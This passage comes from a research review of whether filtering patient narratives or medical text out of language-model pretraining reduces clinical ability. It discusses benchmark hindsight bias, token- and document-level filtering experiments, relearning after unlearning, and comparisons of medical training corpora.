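These drops can't be attributed to the loss of patient narrative alone. According to Yang and colleagues, the extracted terms tend to miss genetic findings, scans and laboratory results as well as family history and the course of the disease. The extraction software also makes mistakes, and both models had trained largely on full-text cases, so bare lists differed from most of their training data. A list can work well if someone has already put the right things on it. With lists from two public research collections, RaDaR found the diagnosis in 53.9% and 48.2% of cases, which is better than it did with the extracted terms at two of the three hospitals. On the first collection, LIRICAL, a program that multiplies likelihood ratios for each term and uses no language model, got the diagnosis right with its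 top suggestion more often than any other method.

### The author who already knew the answer

The person who decides what goes into a vignette usually knows the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this might help a model. They prepared four descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of records from one US hospital. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had to choose the main diagnosis from 50 groups.

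| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Arrival data: the same, plus vital signs, pain score, urgency, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind used in benchmarks, which an AI wrote from the hospital record | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The team instructed the AI to include in the benchmark-style summary only what was known before the patient reached the hospital, and not to hint at the diagnosis. They also threw out any summary that stated the diagnosis. The models still scored 14 points higher with the summaries than with the arrival data.

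The prose doesn't explain the lead, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when the same AI rewrote the arrival data as a narrative with the same instructions. Leaked diagnosis names don't explain it either, because deleting every diagnostic term from all four descriptions left the gap unchanged. Zhu and colleagues then wrote down what would count as a replication and repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients. The lead was 11 points for the summaries and 18 for the discharge histories.

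They illustrate what remains with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman. The record from her arrival says that she feels weak and has a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The later summary says that she has had "black, tarry stools" for two days and takes ibuprofen daily for her knee. Anyone with medical training will think of a bleeding stomach, although the summary never mentions bleeding. She may have told the first nurse about the stools, or the summary may mention them because its author knew about the bleeding and left out her other complaints.

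MIMIC-IV can't settle this because it doesn't contain the notes emergency doctors wrote as they first questioned their patients. The gap therefore mixes the effects of hindsight and ordinary history-taking. Zhu and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, which could be anywhere from zero to the whole gap.

The differences between diseases fit both explanations. The summaries raised accuracy most for intestinal obstruction (48 points), and also improved it considerably for strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel (34 points) and gastrointestinal bleeding (27 points). They didn't help with headache or unexplained chest pain, where the complaint is more or less the diagnosis. For obstruction, one of the most telling words in the summaries was "flatus". Patients rarely volunteer that they have stopped passing gas, so the word could appear because a doctor suspected an obstruction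 and asked about it, or because an author already knew about the obstruction and chose to mention it.

Even when six models could also request blood tests, a scan report and the examination findings, they still did 7 points better starting from the summary than from the arrival data. The study excluded mental disorders, so it can't show how much an author's choices matter when there is no scan to confirm them.

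*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measured more directly how much the choice of facts matters. GPT-5.5 worked on 181 cases of a kind it could solve when given all the information. In one condition, it asked for facts one at a time and was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. In the other, it read the whole case without the official diagnosis and picked the three most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model, given only those three facts and the opening description, was right in 73.5% of cases.

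Some of the 40-point gap arose because requests often returned nothing new, so three requests produced only 2.1 facts on average. When the number of facts was matched case by case, the gap was still 30 points (63.0% against 33.1%). GPT-5.5 had probably worked out the diagnosis by the time it picked the facts, so it was in much the same position as someone writing an exam question.

This changes what the deletion experiments measure. The writer of an exam question chose the details in the patient's history knowing which would matter, so removing the history also removes the writer's help in picking them out. In a clinic, the same patient might mention twenty things, and a model would get less from them.

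### Training on findings instead of stories

None of these experiments changed a model's pretraining text, but they suggest which replacement for patient narratives would do the least damage. Small models seem to do about as well with a list as with a story when both contain the same facts, but they do badly when the conversion loses facts. Rewriting a case report in plain clinical prose should therefore do less damage than fitting it into a schema.

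The rewriting would introduce some false details. The 8% rate for the clinical voice is probably the best guide to published case reports, which doctors write. For text in patients' own words, such as posts on health forums, the rates of 19% and 29% are more relevant. The better models invented far less than the worst, so developers could reduce these errors by choosing a better model. They could also check each number against the source automatically.

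Rewriting a case report would also keep its author's selection of details. That selection helps a model learn medicine, since a report that mentions black stools and ibuprofen teaches the link to bleeding more efficiently than a transcript of everything the patient said. But a model that has seen only well-chosen details may not learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

Chen and colleagues came closest to a training experiment. They generated artificial cases from tables of rare diseases and their symptoms, and had GPT-4o write them up as narratives. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on these cases got 39.1% of diagnoses right, compared with 37.6% for one fine-tuned on real case reports. Fine-tuning apparently did not require real reports, at least for rare diseases.

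There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The artificial cases covered many diseases with few or no real reports, which gave them an advantage unrelated to their form. More importantly, both the model that learned from the cases and GPT-4o, which wrote them, had already been through ordinary pretraining, which includes many human stories. The tables supplied the medical facts, but GPT-4o had learned how patients' illnesses are usually described from its pretraining.

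It is also unclear how much knowledge of people the rewriting would remove. The clinical version of the shopkeeper's case leaves out his shame and his son's worry, but keeps the facts that he abuses his customers and accuses one of witchcraft. A model could learn a fair amount about human behavior from a million such vignettes, but it would learn less about how people describe themselves, which it would need when talking with a real patient. The twelve models in the voice experiment had presumably been trained on a great deal of ordinary speech, and they still scored almost ten points lower when the patient spoke. Nobody has run the same test on a model that learned medicine only from rewritten cases.

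## Experiments that filter medical text out of pretraining

A direct test of filtering would compare one model pretrained with patient narratives and one pretrained without them. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment for patient narratives or for psychological text in general. A medical journal could have published one that these searches missed.

The experiments closest to removing patient narratives remove medical content in general. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretrained language models on web pages with the medical content removed, then measured how much medicine and biology the models still learned. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, because small models know too little about those subjects to show whether a filter works.

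Medicine is therefore the forget domain in these experiments, and biology is the neighboring subject the researchers most wanted to keep. The results show how well filtering works and how much it damages subjects close to the target. They can't show how much medicine a model learns from patients' stories, because these filters were meant to remove medical knowledge, which a narrative filter is meant to keep.

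### How the filter finds medical words

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens as well as whole documents, because medical content often appears in pages about something else. According to their classifier, only about 23% of the pages contain no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The other 40% contain a smaller share, which can still be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for example, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

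To train a classifier, the team needed millions of tokens already labeled as medical or not. It got them from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The tool splits the model's internal activity at each token into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. The labeling had three steps:

1. One AI model described each feature in words, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
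2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above their average).
3. The label then spread to neighboring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, until no more neighbors qualified. This is meant to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole training collection would have taken too much computing power, so the team trained a much smaller classifier to imitate Gemma's labels. The classifier uses two small language models, one that reads forward and one that reads backward, because the words after "virus" may reveal whether it infects people or computers. On web pages, its F1 score was 0.89 out of 1. F1 is a kind of average of precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags). The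 score measures agreement with Gemma's labels, which contain some mistakes.

### Symptoms removed, psychology kept

The paper's appendix defines what counts as medical, based mostly on the topics in MedQA and two other sets of exam questions. The definition treats symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology and neurology as medical, and explicitly treats psychiatry, mental illness, psychology, public health, pregnancy and childcare as non-medical. It doesn't mention patients' behavior, such as stopping a drug or putting off a visit.

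This filter would remove the dizziness, the drug and the cortisol level from the account of the man who stopped his prednisone, but it would probably keep the divorce and the fear of a wheelchair. It might also remove "stopped it suddenly", because the label could spread to those words from the name of the drug. The lenient filter does nearly the opposite, removing the fear and keeping everything else.

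When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one filtered model answered "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The filter had apparently left a good deal of text about people's troubles in the training data and very little about bacteria. This is only one answer from a small model, but a medical AI built on Kumar and Garrabrant's principles would probably make the opposite mistake and give biological causes for social problems.

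### Hiding the words or dropping the page

Rathi and Radford compared three ways to filter medical text, two of which work on individual tokens. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them. The third method, document filtering, drops whole pages that a separate classifier flags as medical.

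Document filtering discards more non-medical text than token filtering. The document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. The team tested models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

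Masking patient narratives, unlike removing them, could let developers keep much of the link between what patients say and what is wrong with them, while giving the model less practice at imitating patients. If the patient's account in the steroid case were masked, the model would still be trained to predict his low cortisol from text that includes his report of stopping prednisone. It would get no direct practice at predicting what he feared or why he stopped. This training method is close to the indicator view of symptoms.

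The model would still learn something about people, because it would benefit from representing anything in the man's account that helps predict his test results. Rathi and Radford warn that masking may let a model develop useful representations of the masked subject. They didn't test masking only the patient's words in case reports.

### How much medicine the models lost

The team trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget. It then measured the loss, the average prediction penalty per token, on medical articles that the models had not seen. To turn a difference in loss into something easier to interpret, it calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

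compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model with only 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the exact figure may depend on extrapolation.

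Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters whose training text left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The effect on the removed subjects grew with model size, while the effect on other subjects stayed small. They suspect that small models mostly learn how sentences work, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn the subject itself. If a model can learn some part of clinical medicine only from patients' stories, an experiment with small models would probably also understate the loss from removing those stories.

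The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance (25%) on MedQA. Rathi and Radford show the accuracies only in a chart. In the main text, they report no noticeable loss on the retained subjects, but in the chart's caption they note that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Other sciences and non-scientific subjects were unaffected.

The near-chance scores are limited evidence that filtering worked, because small models can barely answer MedQA questions even without filtering. The team didn't test its smaller models on these exams after finding that even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. Guessing also yields about 25% accuracy, so a model that has lost most of its medical knowledge can score the same as one that has lost all of it.

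The team also asked the largest models common health questions from web searches, with no answer options, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Token-filtered models were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, according to the main text, or as little as a twentieth as often, according to a chart caption. Relevance and coherence fell by a factor of three or four. A reply only had to read like English to count as coherent, and some failed because the model kept repeating a phrase. The token-filtered models followed everyday instructions about as well as the unfiltered one.

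A model trained without patients' words might therefore have worse problems than missing a clue in what a patient says, but it might at least detect that the subject is outside its knowledge. Filtered models could still tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model could. When the team trained models to refuse health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, and no more everyday requests than before. The document-filtered model generalized badly and refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

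Developers might be able to use this ability to make a narrative-filtered system pass a patient's remarks to a clinician, but the system probably couldn't sort them very well first. In a test of 61-million-parameter models, the token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, two areas of medicine, the subject they had not learned.

### A replication with a finer score

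Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated both document and token filtering on the same collection of web pages, training models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They used nearly the same definition of medicine and again kept psychology. They compared these filters with their own method, also called DETER, which starts with document filtering and adds an occasional training step that lowers the probability the model assigns to medical text. They also applied RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject, to the document-filtered model.

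To avoid the floor in exam accuracy, they gave each model questions without answer options and measured the probability it assigned to the right answer. The score is the same −log *p* as in pretraining, averaged over the answer's tokens. If the logarithms are natural, an increase of 0.69 means that the model gives each token of the right answer half as much probability on average.

The table shows the change from an unfiltered model at 1.03 billion parameters, so larger numbers are worse. The medical column combines MedQA with three other question sets.

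| Method | Medical answers | Biology answers | Other exam answers | Other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

After document filtering, the model gave each token of a correct medical answer about 28% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, compared with about 5% after token filtering. This matches Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering removes far more medical knowledge. Performance on subjects far from medicine hardly fell, even though the document filter dropped a fifth of all the text to catch 99% of the medical pages. More than half of the pages it dropped were not medical.

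Filtering reduced biology knowledge more than the first study suggests. Biology answers kept 64% of their probability per token after document filtering and 36% after token filtering. Some of this loss was intended, since both teams count human physiology as medicine and biology exams usually include some physiology. But a model's knowledge can change a lot even when its score is near the minimum or its multiple-choice accuracy drops only slightly.

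Token filtering also doesn't look more selective in Glarou and Jaggi's replication. At all four model sizes, the loss on biology answers was between a quarter and about a third of the loss on medical answers, and the ratio was almost the same for both kinds of filtering. Rathi and Radford's earlier comparison is the better test of selectivity because it covered many thresholds, while Glarou and Jaggi used one setting per method at each model size. The replication mainly shows that filtering out a large subject also noticeably weakens a model's knowledge of a neighboring one.

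### How quickly the knowledge comes back

A model that has knowledge but doesn't show it should recover quickly with a little more training, unlike one that never learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi tested this by training each model on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical articles, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as the model trained on unfiltered data had before this extra training.

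At 1.03 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. The token-filtered model needed 230,000, RMU 150,000 and DETER 2.09 million. Even the last figure is about 0.01% of the pretraining text, so the filters appear to have removed almost nothing.

The results differ on the exam questions. The next table shows each 521-million-parameter model's loss on medical answers, before the extra training and once it had caught up on PubMed text.

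| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Medical answers before | Medical answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 120,000 | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 180,000 | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| RMU | 160,000 | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | 1,580,000 | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered models had caught up on PubMed text, but they were still about as bad at medical questions as before. A novel's worth of articles is probably enough to learn the standard phrases and common terms of medical papers, but it can't contain much of what a medical student has to know. Loss on running text is therefore a poor measure of how much clinical knowledge a filter removed, and the filters removed more than the short relearning times suggest.

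RMU's removal was superficial. The RMU model began with the largest loss on medical answers, but most of that loss disappeared after 160,000 tokens of further training, leaving the model close to the document-filtered model it had started from. DETER also lost more than half of its initial effect, but only after far more training.

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test at 1.8 billion parameters. To catch up, models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, those trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with removal needed 13 times as many. The roughly fourfold difference between removal and masking suggests that the masked models had learned something from the medical words they could still read. A model would probably also learn from masked patient narratives, which would help it understand patients but leave more of the human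 modeling that the developers wanted to avoid.

### What carries over to patient narratives

All these experiments removed clinical measurements, such as hormone levels, along with patients' complaints, so one could not tell from a near-chance MedQA score whether patients' stories are essential for learning medicine or useless. Neither team reports separate results for psychiatric questions. These might have been informative, because the filters kept psychiatric text but removed most other medical text.

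The labeling method should carry over well to patient narratives. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained token classifiers on the result. These classifiers filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Developers could therefore have a large model label the sentences that describe a patient's beliefs or fears, without first finding the right features inside Gemma. A token classifier trained on those labels might even learn to separate the fear from the behavior in "He stopped because he was afraid".

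The classifier would make mistakes, however. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Flipping one label in ten, for example, raises the error rate to about 19%. Developers can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text. A large enough model will then relearn most of the retained subjects from what is left, but its performance in every subject will suffer somewhat.

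Missing labels weaken filtering even more. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with only half of the training text labeled and treated the unlabeled half as ordinary text. An unfiltered model matched the filtered one on the forbidden subjects after 85% of its training, a compute slowdown of only about 1.2 times.

Text about beliefs and fears is harder to label than medical text, which is full of words that appear almost nowhere else. A sentence like "she put off the visit" could come from a case report or a story about a quarrel between sisters. A narrative filter would presumably miss more of its target than these medical filters did, while removing some sentences that matter clinically. The model could then lose medical ability but keep most of its knowledge of people, which is roughly the half-measure that Kumar and Garrabrant advised against.

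Text about people also overlaps with other text more than medical text does. Roland and colleagues trained small models on two million artificial stories for children, leaving out some of the 48 topics. When stories about a deadline were left out, an unfiltered model matched the filtered model at predicting such stories after 65% of its training. This is a slowdown of only about 1.5 times, because the filtered model had learned most of what it needed from stories on other topics.

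The same may well be true of patients' stories as of the stories about deadlines. A model that had read no case histories could still learn from novels and advice columns that people hide things they are ashamed of. Removing only the patient narratives might then barely reduce the model's understanding of what a patient says, but it would also improve safety little. To make a model ignorant of people, developers would have to filter out a far larger share of the text, and the clinical loss could be much greater.

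The spillover into medicine is hard to predict. Patient narratives are a much smaller target than all of medicine, so the total damage could be smaller than the damage to biology. But case reports mix people and medicine more closely than most texts mix medicine and biology. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate two abilities that overlap substantially.

Filtering works best when the target is a body of specific facts. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining text of models at Anthropic. The models' accuracy on questions about these weapons fell by 33%, measured relative to chance, and they kept their useful abilities.

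A model's habits of dealing with people seem harder to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to stop a model from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents in its fine-tuning data mentioned valid feelings or concerns. Yet when they removed the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible, the model said it as often as before. Removing 25% did little better than removing documents at random. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most such habits before fine-tuning, as part of acting like an assistant.

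That experiment changed only the last stage of training, so it doesn't show that filtering pretraining text would fail, but it suggests that developers shouldn't wait until medical fine-tuning to remove patients' stories. Rathi and Radford likewise found that a filter was about ten times less effective when they switched it on 40% of the way through pretraining.

Model size is the other obstacle to a direct experiment. Among the models in these pretraining comparisons whose size is public, the largest had 5 billion parameters, and the largest tested on MedQA had 1.8 billion. Small models may be equally unsuitable for tests of human modeling. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on questions about characters' false beliefs depends on both model size and the amount of training. A small model trained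 without patient narratives could therefore fail both the medical exam and the false-belief test for reasons unrelated to the filter.

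## Comparisons of models trained on different kinds of medical text

Developers have trained medical models on research papers, textbooks, case reports, hospital notes and web pages. These texts differ a lot in how much they contain about individual patients, so comparing the models gives indirect evidence of what patient narratives contribute. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from a controlled filtering experiment, because the texts also differ in amount, quality and format. Most of the models were also trained on a large part of the web before their medical training, so they had already learned something about how people describe being ill.

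### Where patients appear in medical text

Research papers rarely describe individual patients. *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025) sorted the paragraphs of 4.5 million articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. An AI model labeled 400,000 paragraphs, and a smaller model trained on those labels classified the rest. About 2 million of the 133 million paragraphs (1.5%) described an individual patient's case. A model can therefore be trained on billions of words of medical research that present patients mainly as trial statistics.

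Textbooks mostly state general facts, with occasional vignettes. Case reports follow one patient at a time, but are written by a doctor who already knows the diagnosis. Hospital notes record complaints, history and behavior in shorthand, alongside test results. Patients' own words are mostly found in web forums and online consultations.

### Repeating the case reports

Touchent and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of case reports. They continued training separate copies of OLMo2, a partly trained general model with 7 billion parameters, on different versions of the archive. They trained each copy on 33.6 billion tokens with identical settings. In one version, they repeated every article ten times if it had at least one case paragraph. In another, they did the same for articles mainly about clinical matters, such as trials and treatment guidelines.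 In a third, they dropped paragraphs that the labeling model had rated low in educational value.

| Training text | MedQA | MedMCQA | Professional Medicine | College Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (OLMo2 before medical training) | 45.3% | 41.1% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| Archive unchanged | 44.9% | 41.9% | 59.9% | 70.8% |
| Articles with cases repeated | 42.1% | 39.5% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Clinical articles repeated | 42.0% | 39.4% | 64.0% | 65.3% |
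| Low-rated paragraphs dropped | 45.6% | 43.1% | 58.8% | 68.1% |

Professional Medicine is part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The team takes the rise on this test as a sign that clinical narratives improve a model's reasoning. But Professional Medicine consists largely of patient vignettes, as MedQA does, and on MedQA the extra case reports lowered the score. Professional Medicine also has only 272 questions, so the gain from repeating the case articles was eight more correct answers. The loss on MedQA was 35 fewer out of 1,273, which suggests that the extra case reports did slight harm, if anything.

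The harm may have little to do with the patient narratives. Every copy of the model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the repeated articles displaced others, and a model learns less from the tenth repetition of an article than from a new one. The repeated articles also contained test results and discussion, not just the patient's story. Most importantly, every copy was trained on at least some case reports. A model might learn a great deal from the first thousand and very little from the next hundred thousand, in which case this experiment would miss the benefit entirely.

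Dropping low-rated paragraphs was a little more like filtering out cases. The labeling model gave a 4 out of 5 to 57% of case paragraphs, compared with 87% of review paragraphs, so this version probably lost a disproportionate share of cases. The model trained on it answered ten more questions correctly on MedQA and three fewer on Professional Medicine. Such small differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a large loss.

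### Papers, textbooks and a science-only model

Training on research papers also hardly helped in an earlier experiment. In *PMC-LLaMA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's general-purpose LLaMA model on 4.8 million biomedical papers. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on MedQA rose from 44.54% to 44.70%, a gain of two questions. Adding 30,000 medical textbooks raised the score to 45.56%.

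The papers describe so few patients that the tiny gain is weak evidence about the value of patients' stories. The comparison also included no model trained without patient cases, because the team fine-tuned all of these models on exam questions, including MedQA's 10,178 training questions, before testing them. The scores are noisy too. Training on papers lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on PubMedQA, even though that test's questions come from paper abstracts.

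Galactica is the closest thing to a large language model with little human conversation in its training data. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta trained the 120-billion-parameter model on 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from scientific papers and only 1% from general web pages. They wanted cleaner data rather than a model ignorant of people, but the result somewhat resembles the scientific AI some safety researchers have in mind. Galactica scored 44.4% on MedQA. OPT and BLOOM, two larger models trained on general text, scored 22.8% and 23.3%, about what guessing would give.

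So a model can learn a fair amount of exam medicine without reading many novels or forum posts. It is less clear that Galactica learned it without reading about patients, because its 48 million papers would normally include many published case reports, and the team added training questions from MedMCQA to the pretraining text. Galactica's lead over OPT and BLOOM isn't good evidence about human text either. It also beat both on a set of 57 mostly non-scientific language tasks, so they were probably just weaker models. Galactica's own score of 44.4% is more informative, but it is too far below the 95% that current models score to show whether a science-only model would reach a limit later.

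Later general models overtook the specialized ones. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compares six models of similar size fine-tuned on the same questions. Three general models (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3) beat two models with extra training on medical papers, MediTron and BioMistral. *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern on English exam questions. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 scored 63.9%, MediTron 55.5% and PMC-LLaMA 47.5%.

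This doesn't mean that text about ordinary life is better for learning medicine than medical papers, because the general models were also newer and had better training overall. Their developers haven't published exactly what they were trained on, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the training data included a large amount of biomedical literature. But training on mostly non-medical text evidently did these models no great harm, and a developer who restricts a model to scientific text would lose whatever they gained from the rest.

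### Medical text from the web

Health pages on the web are more likely than journals to contain patients' own accounts. Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of such pages in six languages. They trained Llama 3 on medical books and websites, then repeated the training after adding medical text filtered from a general web collection. Average accuracy on exam questions rose from 64.4% to 67.8%. Two other base models gained 2.9 and 3.7 points.

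The gains are fairly large and appear in all three models. However, the filtered pages made up most of the collection in most languages, so the models also had much more text to learn from. Showing that the patients' accounts caused the gains would require a third version with the same amount of web text but none of those accounts.

A more recent project, *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), came close to making such a comparison. The team started with a general text collection cut into 2 million chunks of about 1,000 words. They ranked the chunks by similarity to questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, separately for each, and kept the top half of each ranking. Text that resembles MedQA should contain more patient stories than text that resembles PubMedQA's research abstracts, so training one model on each selection would have been informative.

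The team trained its model only on the three selections combined, so there are no separate results for each selection. The model also has only 0.1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on exam questions, it scored 25.8% on MedQA without the selected text and 26.6% with it. Further training on pairs of right and wrong answers raised the score to 28.1%, still close to chance. The model's predictions of medical text improved greatly during the same training. Similarly, the filtered models described earlier relearned the style of medical articles long before they could answer medical questions.

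Rahman and colleagues also report that the three selections hardly overlapped, and they conclude that the three kinds of question resemble different regions of the web. But the selections must have overlapped substantially if, as described, each took a million chunks from a pool of 2 million. Together they could contain at most 2 million different chunks, so at least a third of the combined 3 million would be duplicates. Each selection is also half the pool, and it is unlikely that half of an ordinary web collection is medical. The project therefore doesn't show that text resembling patient vignettes can be separated from other medical text this way.

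### Training on cases, conversations and explanations

Larger gains have come from fine-tuning on material that resembles the test. After training a 13-billion-parameter PMC-LLaMA on the papers and books, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on exam questions with explanations, and it scored 49.3% on MedQA. When they added conversations between patients and doctors, mostly from online consultations, the score rose to 54.4%. This is the only comparison here in which adding patients' own words came with a five-point gain on MedQA.

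The team attributes the jump to variety. Until then, every fine-tuning task had been a multiple-choice question, and the conversations taught the model to handle other kinds of request. But the amount of training also grew. Adding facts from a medical database, none of which involved patients, raised the score by another 1.9 points. The same number of conversations about a subject such as drug chemistry might have helped as much, but the team didn't test any such alternative. Even after training on the conversations, the model wasn't very good with patients. When someone described a minor problem under the tongue, it suggested a rather serious disease, which the team considered a likely overestimate.

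Published case reports gave larger gains on a harder test. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 14,489 case reports from PubMed Central in which doctors discussed several possible diagnoses. An AI model rewrote each report as a description of the case, a list of the doctors' reasons and a final diagnosis. The team fine-tuned three small models on 13,092 of these cases and tested them on 897 others. The table shows how often a model named the right diagnosis in one attempt and in at least one of ten attempts.

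| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Ten attempts, before | Ten attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 42.5% |
| MedReason 8B | 24.8% | 30.3% | 38.2% | 50.1% |

The paper's abstract gives an average relative gain of 29% in diagnostic accuracy and 41% in the share of the doctors' reasons that the models mentioned. In the detailed results, the gain is about 41% for accuracy over ten attempts and 29% for the reasons, so the abstract seems to have the two figures swapped.

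The team ran no control without patient narratives, but its MedReason model can partly serve as one. MedReason is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had already fine-tuned on artificial examples of medical reasoning. Before any training on the case reports, it got 24.8% of diagnoses right in one attempt. Llama got 16.1% before training on the case reports and 27.8% after, so the artificial examples produced about three quarters as much improvement as the case reports. On 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Llama scored 7.0% without the case-report training, while MedReason and the Llama trained on case reports both scored 16.9%.

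Over ten attempts, the model trained on case reports did clearly better than the one trained on artificial examples on the team's own test (47.9% against 38.2%), but only slightly better on the journal's cases (30.8% against 29.5%). The control is far from perfect, because the two sets of examples differ in size and style, and the artificial set may well include exam vignettes. Still, practice at medical reasoning seems to explain much of the gain from case reports.

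The models also learned to write the doctors' reasoning rather than the patients' stories. In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors ruled out the disease itself because copper metabolism was normal, ruled out an anti-rejection drug because its level had not risen before the psychosis began, and found no sign of drug abuse. The original Llama answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis", while the fine-tuned one went through the alternatives and answered schizophrenia, as the doctors had. Working through these alternatives requires little human modeling, although someone had to talk with the patient to recognize the psychosis.

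Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of the cases more cleanly. They fine-tuned six models on MedQA's training questions, once with only the answers and once with step-by-step explanations written by GPT-4. The explanations raised MedQA accuracy by an average of 7.5 points. The patient cases were nearly the same in both versions, except that the team dropped some questions GPT-4 got wrong, so the narratives can't account for the gain.

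They then added about 78,000 questions that GPT-4 had written from the 18 textbooks collected by MedQA's creators, and accuracy rose by another 5.1 points. The team had instructed GPT-4 to turn each passage into an exam-style case, with the patient's symptoms and details such as age and sex, so the experiment added tens of thousands of patient narratives. The gain is therefore not evidence that a model can learn clinical reasoning from textbooks without patients. The questions also added explanations and more practice with the exam's format, and no version of the training presented the same textbook facts without patients.

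These results are mildly encouraging for a developer who filters out patient narratives, because explanations help a lot and GPT-4 can produce them in large numbers. But, as with the artificial rare-disease cases, all the models involved had already been pretrained on unfiltered text.

### Hospital notes

Hospital notes contain far more about individual patients than journals do, but training on them helps models most with reading other notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compares twelve models on three tasks that involve reading such notes. Two of the models were small versions of Google's T5 with 220 million parameters and the same general design. One was trained mostly on web text, and the other only on hospital notes from the MIMIC collection. The model trained on notes was better at judging whether a statement follows from a note (85.5% against 81.8%) and at answering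 questions about radiology reports (an F1 score of 0.71 against 0.66).

This comparison is one of the few where the model had no earlier web training and the amount of training was roughly similar. It shows that a model needs practice with the kind of text it will have to read, but not whether the patients' complaints in the notes mattered, since the model also learned abbreviations, sentence fragments and drug names from the notes.

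GatorTron, which was trained mostly on hospital notes, did better than PubMedGPT on two of the three tasks but scored ten points lower on licensing exam questions (MedQA). PubMedGPT was trained only on biomedical papers, which contain few patient cases. It was also about eight times larger and had a different design, so the training text may not be the main reason for the gap. But training on notes about many real patients clearly wasn't enough to make GatorTron good at exam vignettes. Filtering out such notes could therefore harm a model's performance in a hospital more than its MedQA score would suggest.

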